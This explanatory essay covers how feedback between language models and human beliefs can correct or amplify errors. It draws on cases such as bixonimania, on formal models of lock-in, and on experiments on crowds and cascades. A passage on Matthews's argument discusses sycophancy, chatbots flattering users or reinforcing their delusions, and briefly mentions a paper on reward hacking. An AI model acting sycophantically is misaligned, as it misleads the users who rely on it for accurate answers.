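# When Feedback Between AI and Human Beliefs Corrects Error and When It Amplifies It

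## What the loop is and what counts as correcting an error

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can state about the world from text that people wrote. People ask the models questions and adopt some of the answers, and some of what they write afterward is used to train later models. This cycle is a belief loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a feedback loop in which models learn human beliefs from data, reinforce them with generated text and then reabsorb the reinforced beliefs. A model in this loop works as an aggregator, because it combines the beliefs of many people into one answer and gives that answer back to them.

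The loop can spread false beliefs as easily as true ones. Much of the relevant theory is older than chatbots. Statisticians have studied the averaging of opinions since Francis Galton's work in 1907, and since the early 1990s economists have modelled people who copy one another's choices.

### One belief on its way round

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a technique that does not exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the phrase to two papers published in columns in *Bacteriological Reviews* in the 1950s. When the papers were digitised decades later, the process joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from another. The phrase then appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By then it was in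 public text that models could train on. Snoswell and colleagues gave a series of models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Based on their comparison of training sets, the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

In the remaining steps, a person gets the phrase from a model and publishes it, and the publication becomes training text. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. The evidence that chatbots introduced it into these papers is circumstantial. Its use rose in the 2020s, but nobody observed an author copying it from a model, and the two Iranian papers are older than GPT-3.

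Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, deliberately started a loop, which she described in the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and planted it in a few blog posts and in preprints (papers that nobody has yet reviewed) from a non-existent university. The preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots began to suggest bixonimania to users who described sore eyes and long hours at a screen, though only after more likely causes such as conjunctivitis. A peer-reviewed paper then cited it as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström's impression is that the citation made the models treat the disease as more real, which would mean that the loop amplified the original error.

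Experiments also support the step from model to person. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants, in which people absorbed the biases of AI systems and small errors of judgement grew into larger ones. The errors grew more than they did in exchanges between humans, and participants often did not notice the AI's influence.

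### The fast route and the slow route

A statement can pass from one person to another through a model in two ways. The faster is through conversation and search. Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they look up documents when answering and base the answer on them, so a new web page can affect answers as soon as a search index includes it. Conversation is faster still, because the model can use whatever the user pastes in for its next reply. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard in which someone quotes or summarises a single observation and returns it to the model several times, until it looks like independent corroboration. Treating a repeated or returned report as new evidence is double counting.

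The slow route is through retraining, which takes months or longer. It leaves the belief in the model itself, so correcting the original page no longer removes it. The bixonimania case probably involved both routes. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both Common Crawl and live internet access but does not separate their effects.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) puts the slow route in formal terms. Let P(t) be the probabilities that the model of round t gives to each possible next word in some context, and Q(t) the corresponding frequencies in the data for the next round. Idealised training just copies the data, so P(t+1) = Q(t). Suppose that a share a of those data comes from a fixed body of human text, H, and the rest from the current model. Then

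P(t+1) = aH + (1 − a)P(t),

and the gap between the model and H shrinks by the factor 1 − a in every round. With only a tenth of the data from H, the gap halves in about seven rounds. That fits the paper's conclusion that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training. But the model converges on H, which is what people write, and that need not be true. In a belief loop H moves too, because the people who write it have been talking to the models.

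Only some AI-generated text ends up in the training data of later models. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) describes how people choose which drafts to publish, and how ranking, moderation, testing and the curation of training sets then remove more text. Even so, a large amount reaches the public web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. It estimates that 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. On the most heavily linked sites, the share was about 12 percent. These figures measure who or what produced the wording, which may differ from the source of the beliefs, since a chatbot may polish a page that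 expresses its author's own view, or an author may write by hand what a chatbot told them.

### Correction, agreement and confidence

Ground truth is the fact of the matter, as settled by something other than the opinions in the loop, such as a count, a measurement or an election result. A pass through the loop corrects an error if it moves a belief closer to the ground truth, and amplifies the error if it moves the belief further away. For a quantity, the distance is the size of the error. For a yes-or-no claim, it is the gap between the probability someone gives the claim and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Some beliefs, perhaps including moral ones, may have no ground truth in this sense, and for those "correction" either means something else or doesn't apply.

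Agreement and confidence are much easier to observe than correction, and so is a narrowing range of opinion. All of them can increase while accuracy falls. Take three people who estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and who answer 70, 100 and 130. Their average is exactly right. Now a chatbot tells all three that the answer is 110, and they believe it. The average squared error of the individuals drops from 600 to 100, so in that sense they have improved. The error of their average has gone from zero to 10. An identity connects these numbers:

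(average − truth)² = mean of (opinion − truth)² − mean of (opinion − average)²

The last term measures diversity. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) presents this identity as the diversity prediction theorem. It means that people can individually become better informed while their pooled opinion gets worse, and the next model trains on that pooled opinion.

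Real data show a milder form of the same tension. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people without AI help scored 0.778 on average, and a committee formed from them scored 0.821. People who had reduced AI help during training did better individually, at 0.824, but gained less from pooling, with their committee scoring 0.861. When people instead had help during the first half of the actual task, they averaged 0.877 on later cases done without help, and their committee scored 0.932. AI assistance therefore does not always reduce diversity, and its timing seems to matter.

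Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing one another's answers affects a crowd's estimates. They asked 144 people, in groups of twelve, to estimate Swiss geographical and crime figures five times over, and paid them for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the others' estimates or the group average, and some saw neither. Those who saw the others' answers converged and grew more confident, but the group's collective error did not improve significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, which made the range a less reliable guide. The experiment used only six questions, and *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that other experiments found that exchanging estimates helped.

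Models can also converge without correcting the errors they share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had teams of small open models estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly, then let the team members read each other's answers and revise their own. Three rounds reduced the disagreement within teams by 93 percent, but the error that team members had in common on each question hardly changed.

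People can also agree on a falsehood without anyone being careless. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews a model in which people choose in turn between two options. Each person has a private clue and can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues. Once the first two have made the same choice, the third does best to follow them whatever her own clue suggests, and so does everyone after her, so their choices reveal nothing new. If each clue is right 70 percent of the time, and people whose evidence is evenly balanced toss a coin, the group settles on the wrong option about 25 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one person alone. If a long line of people pooled their clues, they could identify the right option almost with certainty.

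People can become more confident in a belief without the belief itself changing. When two independent estimates agree, the standard Bayesian rule adds their precisions (precision is one divided by the variance). Suppose a woman has an estimate with a standard deviation of 10. An AI model learns it from her and later repeats it to her, and she mistakes it for an independent estimate. Her estimate doesn't change, but its standard deviation falls to about 7. In Qiu and colleagues' model, this kind of double counting can lead to lock-in, a state in which a belief has become dominant and new evidence no longer shifts it.

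Diversity can shrink by chance alone. Riis points out that a phrase that makes up a fraction p of all text is missing from a batch of M generated words with probability (1 − p)^M. A one-in-a-million phrase therefore has a 37 percent chance of being missing from a million words. If each generation of text entirely replaced the one before, a phrase lost this way would be gone for good. Riis calls this process drift, and it removes rare truths as readily as rare mistakes.

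### Noise, shared bias and correlated errors

Whether pooling corrects anything depends on how the errors of the people in the pool relate to one another. Suppose n people estimate a quantity whose true value is T, and write the opinion of person i as

x(i) = T + b + e(i).

Here b is a bias common to everybody, and e(i) is that person's own deviation, which averages out at zero and has a typical size (standard deviation) of s. Independent errors are deviations that have nothing to do with each other, so that they tend to cancel. Correlated errors tend to go the same way, for instance because people read the same newspaper or ask the same chatbot. The correlation r runs from 0 for unrelated deviations to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the average is then

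s²[(1 − r)/n + r].

The expression comes from squaring the sum of the n deviations, which gives n terms with an expected value of s² each and n(n − 1) cross terms with an expected value of rs² each, and then dividing by n². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the same result for panels of judges. As n grows, the first part of the expression approaches zero and the second doesn't change. With s = 10, the typical error of the average (the square root of the variance) is as follows.

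| Number of opinions | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 4.5 |

No number of opinions with a correlation of 0.2 can match five independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many correlated judgments match a given number of independent ones. At r = 0.2, it takes 16 to match four and 196 to match 4.9. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already reached the general conclusion that correlation limits how much can be gained by adding opinions, and noted that this limit tends to be low.

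The value of 0.2 is in the middle of the typical range for correlations between human forecasters' errors, which Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives as 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro found far higher correlations between the errors of three leading chatbots. The ceiling is 1/r, so a human crowd in that range is worth at most about three to ten independent people, however large it gets.

Averaging does not reduce the common bias b, which does not appear in the variance. If everyone in the example also guesses 8 too high, the average of the million guesses is typically off by about 9.

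In practice, bias and correlation overlap. Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of a model's answer into its average error over all questions, an additional error specific to the question, and a random remainder. On any one question, the first two add the same offset to every answer the model gives. Over many questions, the question-specific error varies in direction and appears as correlation. Taking a mean or median reduces only the random remainder. The researchers could remove the average bias by bringing in ground truth, recalibrating the models on questions with known answers, but the question-specific errors remained.

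For a fixed crowd, b, s and r are constant, but in a belief loop they change as people and models learn from each other. A thousand web pages that paraphrase one chatbot answer add a thousand to n, but their errors are nearly identical, so they barely improve the pool. One direct measurement is fresh evidence, meaning an observation that enters the loop from the world, and it can improve the pool more than all thousand pages.

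### Four positions on where the loop leads

One view is that models average out individual mistakes, so people who consult them usually end up closer to the truth. Another is that people and models compound the errors they share, because each pass through the loop seems to confirm them. A third is that good AI advice gives people less reason to find things out for themselves, which reduces the human learning that the advice depends on. A fourth is that the same technology can improve or degrade what people believe, depending on how fast the AI updates and how much everyone relies on a single central source.

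## The case that models correct the mistakes of the people they learn from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a language model can sometimes outperform every one of the people who produced its training data, even though it learns by imitating what they wrote. They call this transcendence. This result is the formal core of the optimistic view of the belief loop, because people can improve by listening to a model that is more accurate than they are.

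### How a copy can beat the originals

Suppose that k people answer every question equally often. Zhang and colleagues call them experts, though they may be quite bad at the task. Write f(i, y) for the probability that expert i gives the answer y to some question. A model that imitates the whole group perfectly gives that answer with probability

f(y) = [f(1, y) + f(2, y) + … + f(k, y)] / k.

If the model draws its answers from this mixture, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. So imitation alone never produces transcendence in this setting.

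The improvement comes from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its more likely answers. At temperature 1, the model gives each answer with the probability it learned in training. Near zero, it gives the most probable answer every time, which amounts to taking a vote among the experts.

A model can outperform an expert even if it learns from that expert alone. A student who knows every answer on a test with four options per question, but ticks a box at random 30 percent of the time, scores 77.5 percent on average. A model that has learned from many of the student's attempts also scores 77.5 percent on average at temperature 1. Near temperature zero it scores 100 percent, because it picks the answer the student ticks most often, which is the right one on every question. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this, and a related result for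 groups in which each expert knows one part of the subject and guesses at random on the rest.

They tested the idea on chess. They trained small models on games from a database of about a billion played on the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500 (a higher rating means a stronger player). The training data contained only the moves and results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to several levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

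Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder at different moments, because a vote among them would then remove the blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its data were less varied. In positions that occurred often, the players rated up to 1500 chose from a narrower range of moves than the weaker groups did. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The stronger players presumably tended to make the same mistakes as each other. This suggests that in a feedback loop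 the gain from voting is largely a one-off. If all the weaker players learned to play like the improved model, the next model would have little random error left to remove.

The paper's evidence outside chess is weaker. Several language models answered reading questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately at low temperatures, but the answers were in the passages, and nobody compared the models with the people who wrote their training text. The paper also states that its results show the removal of errors and give no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

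### Denoising, selection and generalisation

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the people it learns from. One is voting, which the paper calls denoising. Another is selection, where the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. The third is generalisation, where the model combines facts that no one person knew all of.

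To study these routes, the researchers needed facts that no model could already have been trained on. They took the structure of a large graph of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had another model replace the people, places and other entities with fictional ones. A typical fact has a form such as "the employer of A is B". The researchers then created simulated experts, each with a partly wrong copy of the graph, and had them write paragraphs about their beliefs. They trained GPT-2 on these paragraphs.

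In the denoising experiment, every expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

Some rough arithmetic shows how the most common answer can be right even when most experts are wrong. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer. If the other 80 scatter over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about two votes, and the right one wins easily. With only five experts, the typical result is one vote for the right answer and one each for four wrong ones, and a third of the time nobody is right. So the method needs many sources as well as scattered errors.

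Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, which makes voting unreliable. Selection can still work, because a model learns from statements, not from a poll of everyone's beliefs. Suppose 900 people out of 1,000 believe a myth about some medicine and the other 100, who work with it, know better. If all 100 specialists write about the medicine and only 45 of the believers do, the correct claim appears 100 times in the training text and the myth 45 times, so the more common claim is correct even though most people believe the myth.

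The condition for this is that people write more about what they know. For two experts, a and b, let r(a) and r(b) be their scores on a question and g(a) and g(b) the shares of the text about that question that each of them wrote. A model that imitates the mixture can beat both of them only if

the average over questions of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] is greater than zero.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 10 percent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 50 percent. If the lawyer wrote 80 percent of the legal text, the doctor wrote 80 percent of the medical text, and each wrote the rest of the other's field, a model that copies the mixture scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 percent. It beats both of them even if its temperature isn't lowered. If they each wrote half the text in both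 fields, the model would score 50 percent, as they do.

Abreu and colleagues varied how closely their simulated experts kept to what they knew. An expert whose beliefs on a topic were correct with probability s wrote down each of those beliefs with probability αs + (1 − α). Someone who knows nothing about a topic therefore never mentions it at α = 1, but writes down a fifth of their beliefs about it at α = 0.8. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the graph, and its accuracy rose with α. But the experiment only covered α from 0.8 to 1, where people mostly avoid topics they know little about. In the medicine example, the myth prevails once more than 100 of its 900 believers write about it, which could easily happen on a popular or contested subject.

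Generalisation is harder. Suppose one person knows which village a painter came from, and another, who has never heard of the painter, knows which province the village is in. Neither can name the painter's home province. Abreu and colleagues tested a model with a billion parameters (small by current standards) on questions like this, which combine facts from different experts. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34 percent of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on which names and relations tend to go together. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the model's score to 37 percent. When the model wrote out the intermediate step first, its score passed 60 percent, because each half was then a question that some expert could have answered.

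Of the three routes, only generalisation gives people a belief none of them held before, but it still works entirely from what they had written down. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out discovery, and nothing in it replaces fresh evidence.

### When the most common answer is wrong

All the gains from voting depend on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 40 percent of sources answer a question correctly and the other 60 percent split evenly among six wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets only 10 percent, so the most common answer is right, and a model sampled at a temperature near zero is right every time even though most of its sources are wrong.

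Now suppose that 45 percent of sources share one wrong answer, 40 percent are right as before, and the remaining 15 percent are split among three other wrong answers. A model near temperature zero would give the shared wrong answer every time, while a person who asked a random source would get it 45 percent of the time.

The table shows what happens in between. Language models usually apply a temperature τ by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one.

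| Temperature | Scattered errors: right answer | Shared error: right answer | Shared error: the shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.1 | about 100% | 24% | 76% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the shared-error case, a moderate reduction in temperature slightly improves accuracy, because it removes the scattered errors before it removes the right answer. Reducing the temperature further removes the right answer too, and accuracy collapses. The two cases cannot be told apart from the model's behaviour, because in both it gives a single answer every time when the temperature is near zero.

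When two answers are almost equally common, a small change in the sources can also reverse the result. If 3 percent of the sources switched from the shared error to the right answer, 42 percent would give the error and 43 percent the right answer, and the model would go from always wrong to always right. A little new evidence that changes a few people's minds can then correct the answer everybody gets.

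If people then repeat what the model tells them, the loop reinforces whichever answer was ahead. Suppose a fifth of the text in the next round repeats the model's answer and the rest keeps its earlier proportions. With scattered errors, the right answer goes from 40 to 52 percent of the text, an outright majority. With the shared error, the wrong answer goes from 45 to 56 percent and the right one falls from 40 to 32.

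### From accurate answers to better-informed people

Few people who ask a chatbot about a drug's side effects are pharmacologists. A chatbot can correct most of its users without outperforming the people it learned from, provided that it repeats what specialists in the subject think and that the users believe it. The social version of the optimistic case relies on this much weaker requirement.

Selection helps explain why a model trained on everyone's writing might favour specialists' views. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* gives two more reasons. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, tends to reduce many plausible replies to one safe and helpful one. Retrieval then moves the answer towards whatever the retrieved documents support. As a result, a user has to make a real effort to get a model to cast doubt on broadly accepted science, such as climate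 change.

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes diverging media technologies, which give people more varied accounts of the world and so drive their beliefs apart, from converging ones. The printing press did this in the sixteenth century, and social media do it now. Network television was converging, since in the mid-1960s 90 percent of the American televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three very similar newscasts. Matthews expects chatbots to be converging too, because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user supplies context. He mentions an OpenAI study that found about half of ChatGPT use consists of asking for information.

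Matthews's main example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car, users of the social network X asked Grok whether the video showed her trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that it didn't, which annoyed many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers, and he thinks later footage confirmed them. He takes this to suggest that an owner's politics do not easily carry over into a model, though he also mentions that Grok had once called itself "MechaHitler".

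The example is good evidence of convergence but weaker evidence of correction. Matthews attributes the agreement to companies training their models on very similar collections of text. If so, the models would probably also have agreed on a mistake that was common in that text. Matthews is also unsure about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot that supports each user's own delusions drives people's beliefs apart. He guesses that this happens to a minority of users, after long conversations, and that the threat of lawsuits pushes companies to prevent it, but he admits that it may be more common than he thinks.

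The philosopher Dan Williams built on Matthews's argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay published in March 2026 on his blog Conspicuous Cognition. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to this essay, where Williams uses it to describe how chatbots return influence to experts. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's summary, the essay argues that social media helped populism mainly by exposing voters to views that established institutions had kept hidden and by making it easier to organise around them. Chatbots work in the opposite direction, because their answers lean heavily towards expert opinion.

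Williams gives a reason to expect this to last, which is that companies make money from accurate models. Alex Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that the most important customers are businesses, and that lawyers, bankers and consultants have little use for a model that misstates facts. Social media companies, by contrast, make money from attention, whether or not the posts that attract it are true.

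This incentive is probably strongest in subjects where customers can check the answers. A law firm that relies on a made-up precedent finds out, sometimes in court, and can change supplier. Someone who asks about the causes of inflation and gets a pleasing but wrong answer may never find out, and may prefer that chatbot. Accuracy on political questions therefore has to come as a by-product of making models accurate for customers who can check, because companies build one model for all their customers.

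Williams also thinks that chatbots are better than human experts at getting people to accept expert opinion. A chatbot can go through the evidence on vaccines and autism for as long as the user likes, while a doctor has ten minutes and has heard the question before. The chatbot can also address the particular study or story that made the user suspicious. When an expert corrects people, they often hear condescension, sometimes rightly, and then accepting the correction means accepting a lower status. Williams suggests that a polite chatbot can give them the same information without talking down to them.

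That is a psychological claim that trials of chatbot conversations can test. A Financial Times analysis offers some support for the wider thesis. But in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel, who have studied political polarisation for years, doubt that chatbots will push people towards moderate or expert views. Williams himself calls the thesis "highly speculative", and Hvylya reports that he bases it mainly on his own use of the models. Any effect could reach many people. Kotran cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 42 percent of American adults used chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose.

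Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, in which specialists would assemble the facts that citizens had no time to find. But Williams also cautions in the essay that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" (quoted in Hvylya), and that a public that gets its views from a few similar models will hold a smaller range of views.

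These two problems make each other worse. Imagine 100 disputed questions, on which the experts' consensus is right about 90 and the average member of the public is right about 60. If everybody adopts the consensus, the average person gains 30 correct beliefs. But on the ten questions the experts get wrong, some outsiders had the right answer and have now abandoned it. Those outsiders were the people most likely to have eventually changed the experts' minds.

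Matthews takes an example of this from the age of network television, which he thinks gave Americans a shared but limited and slanted picture of the world. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the activists who challenged segregation on buses in the American South. A few years later, a reporter could have said the same things on air without trouble. Opinion in the country and in the newsrooms had changed, which was possible because many people had never accepted the networks' view.

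Chatbots might also make it easier to challenge experts. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that easier access to knowledge shifts power towards laypeople, who can use AI to check what politicians tell them. He has argued elsewhere that they can also use it to challenge professionals. A patient can already ask a chatbot whether a prescription fits the current guidelines. That should catch many mistakes by individual doctors, because different doctors make different mistakes. It is much less likely to catch a mistake in the guidelines, because the model learned medicine largely from people who follow them.

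## The case that shared errors compound

When a patient asks a chatbot about a mistaken guideline and the chatbot repeats it, the patient seems to have two sources but really has one. According to the pessimistic view of the belief loop, people count the same source twice in this way on every pass through the loop. Qiu and colleagues modeled this mathematically and derived a condition under which a whole group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer.

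### Counting the same measurement twice

In the model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate a fixed quantity. Each person measures it once per round, with an independent random error, and keeps a private average of their own measurements. People don't talk to each other. They each tell the AI their overall belief, which consists of a best estimate and its precision (higher means more confident). The AI pools these beliefs and announces the result. Each person then combines the announcement with their private average to form the next belief they state.

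The AI and each person combine estimates using the Bayesian rule for independent evidence, which weights each estimate by its precision and adds the precisions. Before combining them, the AI multiplies the precision of each person's belief by a trust value λ₁, and each person multiplies the precision of the AI's announcement by a trust value λ₂. A trust value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring the other's estimate.

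But the AI's answer contains what people told it earlier, so they count the same evidence twice. Qiu and colleagues think developers make the same mistake when they train models on human preferences as if the models had not already influenced those preferences.

Suppose 100 people have each made one measurement, both trust values are 0.11, and precision is counted in units of one measurement. The AI takes in 0.11 units from each person, 11 in all, and announces the pooled estimate. Each person then adds 0.11 of those 11 units, or 1.21, to their own. Only 0.0121 of that comes from the person's own measurement, but the repetition adds up across the group. When the AI next collects beliefs, each person's report includes the 1.21 units that came from the AI. The AI takes in 0.11 of each person's 1.21 units, or 13.31 in all. It has now counted the 11 units it announced as 13.31, about a fifth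 more, although nobody has made a new measurement.

### The threshold

The general case follows from the same bookkeeping. Let x(t) be the AI's stated precision in round t and y(t) that of each person. If the AI makes no measurements of its own, then

x(t+1) = (N − 1)λ₁ y(t)

y(t+1) = (t + 1) + λ₂ x(t).

The term t + 1 is the person's own evidence, which grows by one measurement per round. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

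y(t+2) = (t + 2) + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ y(t).

So the beliefs people held two rounds ago return to them multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, those beliefs return weaker each time, and stated confidence grows in proportion to the evidence. If it is above 1, they return stronger each time, and stated confidence grows exponentially while the evidence still grows by one measurement per person per round.

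Qiu and colleagues express the condition through a trust matrix, a table of how much weight each participant gives to every other. The condition depends on the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which each repeated application of the matrix eventually multiplies the beliefs. If one round of exchange only rescales a pair of precisions x and y by some factor η, then ηx = (N − 1)λ₁y and ηy = λ₂x. Multiplying the two equations gives η² = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the spectral radius is √((N − 1)λ₁λ₂). Beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1 if the spectral radius is below 1, and with probability 0 if it is above 1. At exactly 1 they still reach the truth, but people become overconfident on the way. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for people's private averages, but those always converge on the truth, and the proof concerns the beliefs people state.)

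With 100 people and one AI, N is 101 and the threshold is at a trust of 0.1 on both sides. Trust of 0.09 gives a product of 0.81, and trust of 0.11 gives 1.21. The table gives each person's stated confidence as the number of measurements that would justify it.

| Rounds | Measurements made by all 100 people | Stated confidence, trust 0.09 | Stated confidence, trust 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 23 | 40 |
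| 50 | 5,000 | 219 | 6,149 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 481 | about 756,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 1,008 | about 10 billion |

Soon after round 50, the people in the last column are far more confident than all the evidence in the model could justify. The people with slightly less trust are, if anything, underconfident. After 100 rounds, their beliefs are about as accurate as the average of 1,900 measurements, but their confidence would suit an average of 481.

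### How wrong the locked-in belief is

The theorem proves only that the group misses the exact truth, and the error can be small. When trust is above the threshold, early measurements carry the most weight because they have been through the feedback loop most often. At a trust of 0.11, the first 20 rounds end up with 85 percent of the total weight, however long the process continues. But those 20 rounds contain 2,000 measurements with independent errors, which largely cancel. If a single measurement is typically off by 10, the belief the group settles on is typically off by about 0.2. After 100 rounds, the group is about as accurate as the less trusting group, but only the less trusting group keeps improving.

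Early errors can bias beliefs more, and for longer, if they are correlated. Suppose everybody uses an instrument that reads 8 too high for the first 20 rounds, and then someone repairs it. With trust at 0.09, the bias in people's beliefs falls to about 0.8 by round 200 and keeps falling. With trust at 0.11, it stays at about 6.8 permanently. With random noise alone, the loop would produce overconfident but nearly correct beliefs. For the loop to produce a large and lasting error, many people must share a mistake early on that later evidence would otherwise have corrected.

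Each person's private average still approaches the truth, so someone who ignored the AI and looked only at their own notes would eventually find the mistake. People don't find it, because by round 200 their own notes count as 200 measurements against ten billion.

### A comparison with information cascades

People also lock onto wrong answers in the information cascades that Bikhchandani and colleagues review. In a cascade, people's choices stop revealing their private evidence, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' model people count private evidence too often. A cascade also needs coarse choices, such as adopting or rejecting a treatment. If people can state exactly how confident they are, each statement normally reveals a little of their private evidence, and learning continues. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people state their exact confidence and still lock onto wrong answers.

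Cascades are also much easier to break than lock-in. Everyone in a cascade can work out that it rests on a few early choices, so one new public clue may be enough to make people use their own evidence again, even if that clue is no better than a single person's. In the lock-in model, the same clue would count as one unit of evidence against hundreds of thousands.

In the theory of cascades, an adviser who is slightly better than everyone else can make the group less accurate. The people in the line described earlier have clues that are right 70 percent of the time, and they settle on the right option about 75 percent of the time. If the first person's clue is instead right 71 percent of the time, and everybody knows it, the second person does best to follow the first, as does everyone after, and the whole line is right only 71 percent of the time. A chatbot that is slightly better than its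 users, and that they all consult before they think, would have the same effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, where the judges voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior ones gave their opinions before they heard the senior ones.

Language models that see each other's choices also form cascades. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment, in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. They used 13 models to simulate 168,480 listeners, each with an assigned taste in music. Each listener chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. When listeners could see earlier recommendations, the results moved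 away from what the same model recommended independently. On average, this shift was about nine times as large as in the human data when titles appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. The human cascades tended to correct themselves as more people chose, while the models' cascades generally did so less.

Weaker models were more susceptible. When the popular songs were listed at the top, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. The comparison with people is rough, because the humans heard different songs and the models only read lyrics. There is also no correct answer for how popular a song should be, so the experiment measures how far choices depart from independent judgement, which is not necessarily error.

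### Simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues first tested their hypothesis in a simulation with 100 agents, each played by the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum Change My View, such as whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had access only to the agents' opinions, and then revised their opinions according to a preset level of trust. GPT-4.1 scored each opinion from 0 to 1.

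On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents started in two camps with an overall average near 0.5 and finished clustered around 0.9. Averaging alone would have left them near the middle, so something in the models or the instructions must have pushed them outward. One possible cause is the prompt, which described the authority as having expertise and required agents to take an unambiguous stance. The simulation also included no outside observations, so it shows that agents can converge on the opinions of a source that has learned everything from them, but not whether fresh evidence would have brought them back.

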